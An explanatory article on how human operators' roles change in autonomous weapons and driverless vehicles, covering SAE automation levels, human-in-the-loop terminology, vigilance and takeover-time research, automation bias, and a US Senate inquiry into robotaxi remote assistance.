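# Human operators in autonomous weapons and driverless vehicles: why their changing role complicates regulation

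## What did operators of vehicles and weapons do before automation, and what do they do now?

The operator of a vehicle or weapon is the person who drives, supervises, assists or commands it while it is in use. Traffic law and international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) both developed around a single operator who controlled the machine, owed legal duties in using it and was responsible for the harm it did. Automation has moved much of that control to software. Robotaxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, and some naval guns can shoot at incoming missiles without anyone pulling a trigger for each shot. People are still involved in both, but often from a distance, well beforehand or only when something goes wrong. Rules written for a driver at the wheel or a soldier with a rifle can suit these roles poorly.

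A driver who brakes for a pedestrian watches the road, notices movement at the kerb, recognises a person about to cross, decides to stop and presses the pedal. A soldier who fires at a target similarly spots a figure, identifies it as an enemy fighter rather than a civilian, decides to attack that person at that moment and pulls the trigger. Engineers can automate any one of these steps and leave the rest to the human. The operator's role depends on which steps are automated and what the human must still do about them.

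### From the brake pedal to the empty driver's seat

The usual vocabulary for vehicles comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually cited as J3016, sorts driving automation into six levels. SAE International has not replaced the April 2021 edition, but a revision is under way. It began in August 2023, according to the German standards institute DIN's project page for the international version, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

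The levels are based on the dynamic driving task, which is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It doesn't include choosing a destination or departure time.

At Level 0 the driver does all of this, even in a car with automatic emergency braking, because that system intervenes only momentarily and does none of the continuous driving. At Level 1 the car handles either steering or speed (with adaptive cruise control, for example), and at Level 2 it handles both. A Level 2 car may well slow down for the pedestrian, but it can recognise only some of what appears on a road, so the driver has to watch throughout and brake if the car does not.

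The larger change comes at Level 3, where an automated driving system, made up of hardware and software, performs the whole driving task, including watching the road. The person in the driver's seat no longer has to supervise but must remain able to respond to an alert. SAE International compares this to hearing a telephone ring without having been watching the telephone. The alert comes when something fails, or when the car is about to leave its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the manufacturer designed the feature (motorway traffic jams in fair weather, for instance). The system keeps driving for at least several seconds, during which the person must take the wheel or stop the car.

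The fallback is this response to a failure or to the end of the operating conditions. At Level 4 the system also performs the fallback, so no human needs to be available. It brings the vehicle to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition, which could mean parking on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on or simply stopping in the lane. Level 5 works the same way on any road and in any conditions that an ordinary skilled driver could manage. While the system drives a Level 4 or 5 vehicle, everyone aboard is a passenger, including a person asleep behind the steering wheel.

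Regulators who use these levels can learn from them what the human should be doing, but not whether the human is doing it. The manufacturer assigns a level based on how it intends the feature to work, and SAE International concedes that no set of tests could conclusively establish it. A person who dozes off in a Level 3 car is still its "fallback-ready user", and a Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 even while a test driver in the car supervises the whole drive.

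Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, object that a single scale from 0 to 5 merges the system's capability with the human's responsibility, and they would describe the two separately. Their own evidence is slight, consisting of a workshop with seven experts in Europe and a reading of some manuals and press material. But they also cite a survey in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, although no Level 3 car had reached the European market at the time. SAE International insists that the numbers are names and not a ranking, but some manufacturers advertise "Level 2+".

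### The people around a driverless vehicle

Once the driver's seat can be empty, the word "operator" covers several jobs. The *driver* performs some or all of the driving task in real time. The *in-vehicle supervisor*, who watches the automation and corrects it, is also a driver, either at Level 2 or as a test driver in a prototype. At Level 3, the person in the seat must instead be ready to take over when prompted.

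A *remote driver* steers, brakes or accelerates without using the controls in the driver's seat. SAE International counts even someone who stands next to a car and holds down a button on the key fob while it parks, ready to let go if a dog runs into its path. A *remote assistant* gives a driverless vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation its system cannot manage, but the system goes on driving. The assistant might draw a new path around unannounced roadworks. A *fleet manager* checks that vehicles are fit for service, sends them out, and arranges help and deals with the police when one gets into trouble. SAE International divides this work between dispatchers and other fleet staff, and someone who does this work may also act as a remote assistant.

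The line between remote assistant and remote driver is in dispute. In February 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo told a US Senate committee that its remote staff provide guidance but do not remotely drive its cars. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman argued that a person who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is completing part of the driving task. Waymo had described such help as just one more input to the vehicle, and Koopman pointed out that an accelerator pedal is also an input.

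J3016 partly supports both sides of the argument. It defines the dynamic driving task to include recognising and classifying objects. Yet in one of its examples of remote assistance, a person looks through a stopped vehicle's cameras, recognises the obstacle ahead as an empty bag, and instructs the vehicle to proceed. SAE International calls this assistance because the automated system still carries out the driving, whereas Koopman gives more weight to who recognised the obstacle. The classification matters because a driver ordinarily needs a licence, and some countries have begun to define separate legal titles for remote staff.

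### Identifying, selecting and engaging a target

A soldier's attack involves more tasks than pulling the trigger. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) lists acquiring, tracking and identifying possible targets, aiming, selecting and prioritising specific targets, timing the shot, homing in, and detonation. Three tasks matter most legally. Identifying a target means establishing what it is, selecting it means choosing it for attack, and engaging it means using force against it. The US military's directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator. States at the UN have argued over the definition for years.

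Machines have long done much of the work of finding and hitting a target. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers to find it, and may have only seconds to decide. After launch, a computer on the missile steers it. The pilot still chooses the specific target and decides whether to launch.

Writers usually describe the human's remaining role by its position relative to a "loop". With a human *in the loop*, the machine waits for an operator to approve each strike. With a human *on the loop*, the machine attacks by itself while a supervisor watches and can halt it. With the human *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene after activation, and the last human decisions are those of the commander who set the limits (which area, what kind of target, for how long) and of whoever launched the weapon. Scharre and Horowitz use the terms in roughly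 this way. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes "out of the loop" more strictly, as the complete absence of humans from the process. A missile that someone deliberately launched under orders hardly fits that description, even if nobody can intervene once it is in flight.

Weapons with a human on the loop have existed for decades. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from a US advocacy group, names the Phalanx gun and the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems among those that can select and engage targets without a human firing each shot. The operator's role can change during a fight. A person normally has direct control of Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980, but if more missiles arrive than a person can track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode and then supervises it. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control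 in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with supervised defensive systems of this general kind. Humans control these systems by setting the rules of engagement, deciding when to turn them on, and watching them in case they need to be turned off.

A description of a human as "in the loop" has to name the task, which people rarely do. *Principles into Practice* gives the example of the AMRAAM, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. The pilot is in the loop for the decision to launch but not for the missile's final guidance to the target. Scharre and Horowitz illustrate the point with a land mine and a toaster. Both run on simple mechanical switches with no human in the loop, but only the land mine is a matter for the law of war.

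Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US directive in 2023, now proposes dropping the term "loop" altogether. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that it implies a continuous oversight that even ordinary missiles do not have, and prefers to speak of human judgement before the use of force. He imagines a missile that uses computer vision to find enemy aircraft where radio links do not work. A commander authorises the attack and an operator launches the missile, so two people have exercised judgement even though nobody can overrule the missile afterwards. But "judgement" would also describe the role of a supervisor who can switch a weapon off after launch. The difference matters a great deal to a civilian who wanders into view at that point, because only the supervisor could still stop the attack.

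The roles in the two fields can be matched by what the person can still do, though some of the matches are approximate.

| What the person does | Vehicle | Weapon | Where the pair comes apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performs the task on the spot | Driver at the wheel | Soldier who aims and fires | The driver tries to avoid people; the soldier may lawfully aim at some |
| Performs it from a distance | Remote driver | Pilot of a remotely flown drone | An enemy may be trying to cut the drone's link |
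| Answers when the machine waits | Remote assistant | Operator who approves each strike | The assistant helps a trip continue; the operator authorises force |
| Watches and can step in | In-vehicle supervisor | Supervisor with a veto | The driver also performs part of the task |
| Waits for an alert | Fallback-ready user (Level 3) | No close counterpart | |
| Sets the terms beforehand | Fleet manager | Commander who sets limits before launch | The fleet manager can still send help; the commander may have no way to reach the weapon |

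### Three legal jobs that one person used to do

The driver who braked for the pedestrian had three legal roles. The driver controlled the car, owed other people on the road a duty of care as a licence holder, and would have been the first person to answer to the police, a court or an insurer if the car had struck the pedestrian. The soldier with the rifle likewise controlled the weapon, had duties under the law of war and as part of a chain of command, and could stand trial for an unlawful killing.

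Armed forces had begun to divide these jobs well before anyone worried about autonomous weapons. Horowitz and Scharre describe a pilot who is responsible for carrying out a bombing mission against a fixed target that lawyers, staff officers and commanders chose in advance. When aircraft support troops in contact with the enemy, a controller on the ground may make the main decision. Still, in each of these cases a human makes every important decision and can answer for it.

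When software controls the machine instead of the operator, duty and accountability have to fall on someone who did not perform the act. In a robotaxi, the candidates include the manufacturer that chose the operating conditions, the fleet manager that sent the car out and the assistant who told it to go ahead. For weapons, *Autonomous Weapons Vs. Humanitarian Law Accountability*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA, mentions states, commanders, operators, programmers and manufacturers. Even with this many candidates, there may be no one who is held accountable. Horowitz and Scharre describe the worry that a weapon might malfunction and strike a target that no human chose, leaving what lawyers call an accountability gap, in which no human seems responsible for the error.

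Technical vocabulary cannot fill this gap. SAE International warns that "driver" and "operate" may mean something else in law, and it discourages using "control" loosely because the word has several legal meanings in addition to its engineering ones. Nobody can assign the leftover duties to the machine either. Waymo's help pages describe the car as responsible for its own driving, but Koopman replies that a car is not a legal person and cannot be legally responsible for anything.

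### Stopping, and whom the law protects

Two differences between the fields limit how far a rule for one can serve the other. The first is that a car can usually stop. Stopping can be dangerous, especially in a live traffic lane, but engineers can use it as the default response to nearly every failure, and the minimal risk condition depends on it. A robotaxi that loses contact with its remote assistant can pull over and wait. Many weapons have no equivalent. Horowitz and Scharre observe that nobody could call back a projectile after launch until fairly recently, when some advanced missiles gained the ability to abort or change target in flight. A supervisor can turn off an automatic defensive gun, but if a missile is approaching the ship, turning off the gun may kill the crew. The second difference is that enemies in war try to break the link between human and machine. Jamming in Ukraine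 has disrupted remotely piloted systems, which Horowitz notes is one reason armed forces want weapons that can work without a link.

The other difference is whom the law protects. A driver owes care to everyone on or near the road, so an automated car can brake correctly for a person at the kerb without establishing who they are. The law of war permits attacks on combatants and military objectives, but it requires attackers to distinguish them from civilians, to refrain when the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage, and to take precautions. Whether a soldier, or whatever replaces the soldier, may lawfully fire at a person therefore depends on who that person is, and the answer can change in a moment if the person drops a rifle and raises both hands.

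## Can a person reliably supervise a machine that seldom needs help?

A person behind the wheel of a Level 3 car, a test driver in a prototype robotaxi and a sailor supervising an automatic gun may have almost nothing to do for long stretches, and then have to do something difficult quickly. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why people tend to do this badly. She was thinking mainly of industrial process plants, where computers had taken over much of the control room's work, but her argument applies to any machine with a human on standby.

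An engineer who considers operators unreliable will automate as much as possible, which leaves the operator with what Bainbridge calls "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". The operator mostly watches the automation and takes over when it fails. Because the automation now does the easy, frequent work, the operator loses the practice that made the hard work manageable. When experienced operators move a plant to a new setting, they make few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, while beginners overshoot in both directions. Someone who has only watched for years may have slipped back to the beginner's level, and has to take over when something has already gone wrong. Operators seem to know this. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the staff would otherwise switch it to manual.

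An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks context. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must act at once has much less information to go on. Checking the automation in advance is no easier. If a company installed a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the person cannot verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. They may look acceptable for too long, because automatic control can compensate for a growing fault until it reaches its limit. For example, a steering system might correct for a slow puncture.

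Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast a failure unfolds and whether the machine can stop. If stopping is simple and inexpensive, the machine should stop itself, as a robotaxi does when it reaches a minimal risk condition. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. In slower cases, operators need regular practice, either by running the plant by hand briefly each shift or by using a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults, so training must teach general strategies. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the most spending on operator training.

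### Watching for something that rarely happens

Bainbridge drew on other people's studies, and the part of her argument backed by the most experiments concerns attention. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. Despite their training and obvious motivation, they missed more and more of the blips on their screens as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated it in the laboratory.

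Mackworth's Clock Test imitated the radar task. For two hours, observers watched a pointer move round a clock-like dial in single steps and had to report each occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies review of this research that pays special attention to tank crews, reports that detection accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly. Many later experiments found the same pattern. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15.

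*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University in Canada, reports results from three laboratories whose observers had about 30 signals an hour to find. The observers detected roughly 67% to 85% of the signals at first and 50% to 75% by the end. Someone supervising a reliable machine would probably do worse. A test driver in a good prototype might need to intervene far less than 30 times an hour, and people detect a smaller share of signals, more slowly, when signals are rarer.

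Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call in mid-session or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. There is therefore some experimental support for limiting the length of a watch, but little for a rule that merely tells supervisors to stay alert. According to Bainbridge, making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Psychologists still disagree about what causes the decline. People may become worse at telling a signal from its background, become more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or simply stop looking.

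Evidence is mixed on whether real supervision holds attention better than watching a dial, which is duller than a road. In one group of experiments that the National Academies describe, people monitored 6 to 36 sources for hours with little or no decline in performance, though they were far from perfect throughout. In another experiment, people who watched three displays got worse from the first signal onwards. Training can help. After several hundred practice trials had made detection automatic, people's performance held steady for the whole session. But people can only practise detecting signals that someone can specify beforehand, so training helps less with unfamiliar failures.

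A little evidence comes from outside the laboratory. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (2025) includes a survey of driverless-taxi test operators, in which 43.8% reported feeling bored and tired after driving for an hour. The survey did not count any hazards they missed.

One response is to have the machine monitor the person. It would need to measure situation awareness, which means perceiving the things that matter, understanding them and anticipating what they will do next. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) explains that many existing tests require an experimenter to freeze a simulated task and ask questions. That can't be done to a driver in traffic, so researchers are looking for bodily signals that would reveal awareness without an interruption. Even a good monitor would solve only part of the problem. An alarm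 can wake a driver who has dozed off, but the driver still has to work out what is happening on the road.

### Taking back control

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control, with 4,556 participants in total. Each study measured the time from an alert, or from the start of a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 average times, for different groups and conditions, had a mean of 2.72 seconds, a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 90 metres in 2.72 seconds and 660 metres in 19.79 seconds.

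Some of these people were watching the road when the alert came, and others were reading or holding a phone. When a study compared two conditions directly, Zhang and colleagues could estimate how much time each one added.

| Condition | Compared with | Average time added |
|---|---|---|
| Visual alert only | Alert by sound or vibration | 1.41 s |
| More time available | Less time available | 1.35 s |
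| Using a handheld device | Not using one | 1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | Staying alert | 1.19 s |
| First takeover | Second takeover | 1.00 s |
| Other traffic nearby | No traffic | 0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task | No other task | 0.29 s |

The figures for alerts, closed eyes and traffic come from five or fewer studies each. Age made no consistent difference, perhaps because older drivers tend to take over promptly even when they don't strictly need to.

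Drivers who have more time use it, for instance to check the mirrors or adjust their seating position. The 19.79-second average came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown. A slow takeover may therefore be careful, while a fast one may involve severe braking or steering. Zhang and colleagues declined to derive a safe warning time from their averages because crashes may result from extreme cases, such as a driver who is asleep. The averages also omit participants who never reacted, which makes drivers' performance look somewhat better than it was.

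Another weakness is the reliance on simulators, since only five of the 129 studies used a real car. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles and compared Zhang's figure with the average they calculated for 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, which was 1.14 seconds. The setting may not fully explain the gap. Participants had another task in 377 of Zhang's 520 conditions, and drivers on the road would have been quicker if they were already watching traffic. Simulator studies can also underestimate takeover times. Most of them put the same people through several trials, and people are faster the second time, whereas the owner of a reliable car might go months without an alert.

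A few drivers take much longer than most to take over, and Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed warning period can suit everyone. A very long warning could also fail, because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest instead that the car predict how long the current driver will need and add a buffer. The car would then have to judge the driver's state correctly, which brings back the problem of measuring awareness.

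People who supervise vehicles from a desk can also be slow to respond. Newcastle University (2024) reported that when a driverless vehicle needed intervention, a reading task slowed remote drivers' reactions by an average of 5.3 seconds and their decisions by 4.2 seconds. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels another 74 metres in 5.3 seconds. Touch alerts may help. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied people supervising autonomous ground and aerial vehicles in hazardous conditions. Touch cues, with or without visual ones, gave them better situation awareness than visual cues alone and did not increase their workload. The study measured both with rating scales, so it does not show whether touch cues would help a supervisor stop a vehicle sooner.

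Even a perfectly attentive supervisor is too slow for some weapons. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), a former US Navy fighter pilot turned robotics professor says that people take about half a second to act on a problem after seeing it, and that this is why defensive systems are allowed to fire at incoming rockets by themselves. Some weapons send back pictures until impact, which gives the operator a brief chance to redirect them. But people under time pressure tend to overlook relevant information, as they did long before autonomous weapons. In 1994, US fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people aboard.

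### Accepting or rejecting the machine's answer

Even an alert operator with enough time can make mistakes by trusting the machine too much. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good advice.

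Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. They then usually received a second opinion from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser had completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it.

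Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI from knowledge, familiarity and experience. Among people who received AI advice, the predicted chance of changing an answer was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. They attribute this to beginners' overconfidence: people who know a little about AI trust it too readily, while people who know a lot have learned its limits. But they counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the 25% measures the advice's influence, only some of which was harmful.

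The public's results may also be a poor guide to how soldiers behave. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to identify the aircraft, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds with correct advice, where this mistake was impossible. When Kahn and colleagues modelled only the rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

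The cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they heard that it had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when testing was still under way, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education and experience with AI explain the difference, but they cannot prove it, because the cadets took the survey in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, before many people had used AI tools. The cadets were also students answering a 12-minute survey for a tiny course bonus, in conditions very different from those in a command post under attack.

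Cadets and civilians showed similar levels of algorithm aversion, failing to switch to correct AI advice in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials respectively. These figures seem too high to reflect distrust alone. The number of trials is close to the total for all the easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that the count includes people who were right from the start. Still, rejecting good advice can be just as deadly as following bad advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, a US warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting a correct identification by its Aegis system.

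Neither experiment tested whether people fail to act when the machine gives no warning, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. That error is more relevant to someone supervising a car that drives towards something it has not recognised. A survey of individuals also cannot capture pressure from the organisation. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures call for more trust in a system than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with whoever wrote the procedures. Horowitz and Kahn mention an established practice of defaulting to automated settings as one contributor to the fatal Patriot missile accidents of 2003.

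### How many machines can one person handle?

Fleet owners have an obvious financial reason to give each operator several machines. Robotics researchers estimate the limit from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine can run before it needs a person, and interaction time is how long the person then spends on it. Once the operator has helped one machine, that machine's neglect time is available for helping others, one interaction each. This gives

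number = neglect time / interaction time + 1

where the 1 is the machine that the operator helped first. If each vehicle runs for 20 minutes between requests and each request takes 1 minute, one person can handle 20/1 + 1 = 21 vehicles. Now suppose that each interaction also involves 3 minutes of waiting during which the operator cannot turn to another vehicle, perhaps for a video link to connect or for traffic to clear. An interaction then occupies 4 minutes, and the answer drops to 20/4 + 1 = 6. The vehicles are exactly as reliable as before.

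Both answers assume that requests arrive at even intervals, and they leave the operator no spare time. Real requests bunch together. Suppose they come at random, independently of one another, and all the other vehicles are running when the operator starts on a request. The chance that at least one of those vehicles will request help before the operator finishes is then about 63%. This is true for both the fleet of 21 and the fleet of 6, because the formula gives each just enough vehicles to fill the neglect time. Cutting the larger fleet to 11 vehicles only reduces the chance to about 39%.

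Requests for help also often share a cause. A flooded road or a mobile network failure can stop many vehicles at the same moment. If the whole fleet stops together, the last vehicle waits 20 minutes for the operator, whether the fleet has 21 vehicles or 6. In war, an attacker may cause simultaneous requests on purpose by firing many missiles at once.

In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when several vehicles request help at once. Their 23 participants, none of whom worked in the industry, had 120 seconds to guide one to four simulated vehicles through roadworks. Participants could handle several requests at once, but their performance suffered, and four had already proved highly demanding in pilot tests. They resolved the fewest requests when they had to draw each vehicle's path by dragging a mouse, and they preferred to choose from paths that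 the system suggested. At the standard zoom level, drawing took at least ten inputs per vehicle and choosing took three. Better design can therefore let one person supervise more machines by shortening each interaction. Trained staff would probably do better than these participants, but the experiment left out latency, the delay in the link, which would make the work harder.

Watching vehicles is a different job from helping them. Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) concludes that one person can safely monitor up to five in services such as driverless buses and robotaxis on fixed routes. The researchers found that people monitored best with five to seven vehicles and could cope with brief surges of up to nine. With as few as three, they tended to micromanage and often called for human control when a vehicle did not need it.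 A moderately busy supervisor may therefore be better than an idle one, which fits the finding that people detect more signals when signals are frequent. Bainbridge likewise thought that operators who dealt with alarms throughout the day would keep their skills. But they would mostly be practising on routine problems and might still be beginners in an emergency.

The formula also depends on a machine detecting when it needs help. If a vehicle misreads the scene and continues without requesting help, it counts as one the operator can safely neglect. The operator would have to notice the mistake unprompted, on one of several screens, and might have only a few seconds to act.

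## What do remote operators of driverless vehicles do, and what limits them?

When a driverless vehicle detects that it needs help, it contacts a remote assistant, who may be thousands of miles away. Much of what the public knows about this work comes from an inquiry that the US senator Edward Markey began in February 2026. He wrote to Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, and to six companies that run or develop driverless cars and shuttles: May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven replied, though none answered every question.

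### One request, from question to answer

In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compared Aurora's remote assistants to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers. The assistants respond when a lorry sends a request, for example at an unusual road closure, rather than watching the lorries drive.

Waymo described the process in more detail. According to Ryan McNamara, its head of operations, the driving system sends a request when it meets something ambiguous, even if it could confidently go ahead without help. Software matches the request with a free agent certified for that type of question. The agent looks at the scene and answers the question or suggests a path. The system then uses or rejects the advice, and the agent returns to a pool to wait for a request from another vehicle. This takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The system remains in control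 throughout, and it usually resolves the problem itself before the agent replies.

Agents handle requests of varying difficulty, from checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty to suggesting a route around an obstacle. In one example Waymo has published, an agent suggested a path, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter that path. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make room, the agent proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so.

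Other companies divide the work a little differently. A Motional vehicle stops and sends a plan, which the agent can approve or replace, for example with two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area. If that fails, Motional sends someone in person. May Mobility's agents can give permission as well as information, by approving manoeuvres that the company has not cleared in advance. Zoox's agents can see and hear what the vehicle's sensors pick up, and can also see its planned next move.

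The reasons vehicles need help change as the software improves. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. These are shares of all interactions, so they don't measure how often a vehicle needed help.

Remote staff also deal with the aftermath of accidents. In California, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a child, who suffered minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The agent had no part in the braking. Waymo does not design its cars' requests to remote staff for avoiding collisions, which happen too quickly to wait for an answer.

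### Moving a vehicle from a distance

Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey that its staff may also drive a vehicle remotely in service. Tesla's Karen Steakley said they do this only after every other intervention has failed. Staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. Remote driving lets them move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for a recovery crew. Staff can also "nudge" a car a short distance forwards or backwards at low speed, change its path, or reboot its systems.

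Waymo has what looks like a similar tool. If a car has stopped beside the hard shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, until it is out of the traffic lane. McNamara wrote that nobody had used the tool outside training, and that Waymo had never used remote driving. The second claim is harder to interpret, because an agent who starts a car moving in a chosen direction is doing something very close to driving, even if a computer turns the wheels.

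There is less public information about remote operators in China. McNamara claimed that Chinese and American companies use remote driving, but he was describing his own company's competitors and relied on press articles. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports more generally that robotaxi companies around the world use remote staff to monitor and control vehicles to varying degrees.

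### What the seven companies disclosed

Markey (2026) asked each company 14 questions about what remote staff may do, how often vehicles request help, where the staff work, what licences they hold, how long messages take to travel, and whether remote assistance had ever contributed to a crash or near miss. He also asked for internal policies, including those on the number of vehicles per operator. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, combines the replies with follow-up correspondence.

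| Company | Where remote staff work | Delay in one direction | Driver's licence | Can staff move the vehicle directly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | US | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms | US | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | US, with a few exceptions for disability | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | US | No |
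| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed | US | Yes, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms from US sites, 250 ms from abroad | Philippine licence for staff there | Only with the 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | United States | Worst case 333 ms | US | No |

Every company refused to disclose how often its staff intervene. May Mobility argued that the figures would mislead because companies don't count interventions in a standard way, and Waymo argued that they would help its competitors. Waymo also considers the total number of requests unimportant because its cars resolve most of them on their own. That is a reasonable objection to counting every request, but not to counting those on which a car waits for a person. Judging whether a company has enough staff would require that count and the share of staff answers that are wrong.

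The companies' answers about crashes were no more complete. Motional reported no crashes or near misses in which remote assistance played a part. Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential, and Zoox referred Markey to the crash reports it files with the government.

Waymo also treats its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, but McNamara's letter contains figures for a rough estimate. Waymo had more than 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote agents on duty at any time, half of them in the Philippines. That is about 43 vehicles per agent. By the formula for machines per operator, one agent could handle that many only if each vehicle ran without help, on average, for at least 42 times as long as an agent took to help it.

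The true workload is probably lighter than 43 vehicles per agent, because some of those vehicles are parked or charging at any given moment. Waymo's fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week, and 70 agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so the fleet drove about 340 miles for every hour an agent was on duty. The cars therefore can't be relying on continuous human guidance on an ordinary day. But both figures are averages over the whole fleet, and agents can answer only the types of request they are certified to handle, so neither figure is a good guide to the workload on a bad evening in one city.

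Markey's main complaint about staffing was that Waymo used remote agents in the Philippines. It was the only company with remote staff overseas, and he worried about cyberattacks, slower connections and agents who had never passed an American driving test. Waymo answered that it trains these agents in local road rules and retrains all agents every six months, and that only staff in the United States handle collisions and other complex emergencies. A Philippine licence shows that someone can drive, but it is weaker evidence that they know when Texas law requires a car to stop for a school bus.

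Working conditions vary widely too. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, day or night. May Mobility's work for less than eight hours, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. In the vigilance experiments, attention flagged within half an hour, but participants were searching for rare signals. Most remote assistants answer a series of separate requests, so the findings may not apply to the longer shift. A quiet night with few requests would be closer to the experiments.

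### How far a car travels during the delay

In his letters, Markey cited research in which a latency, or link delay, of 300 milliseconds impaired remote driving. His office later described this research in a report as showing that such a delay can make remote driving dangerous. The office acknowledged in the report that nobody has established how long a delay would be dangerous for remote assistance.

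Transmission delay increases the distance a remotely driven car travels before it starts to brake. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second. If images take 250 milliseconds to reach the operator, which is Waymo's median figure for its overseas staff, the car is already about 3.5 metres further on than it appears. If the operator's command takes another 250 milliseconds to travel back, the two delays add about 7 metres. If the operator also needs one second to notice a hazard and press the brake, the car will travel nearly 21 metres before it begins to slow down, compared with about 14 metres if the same person were in the driver's seat.

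Speed limits make a large difference. The table keeps the half-second of delay and the one-second reaction and changes only the speed.

| Speed | Distance lost to the link | Distance while the person reacts | Total before braking starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 6.9 m | 13.9 m | 20.8 m |
| 16 km/h (Tesla's 10 mph limit) | 2.2 m | 4.5 m | 6.7 m |
| 3 km/h (Waymo's 2 mph tool) | 0.4 m | 0.9 m | 1.3 m |
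| Stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

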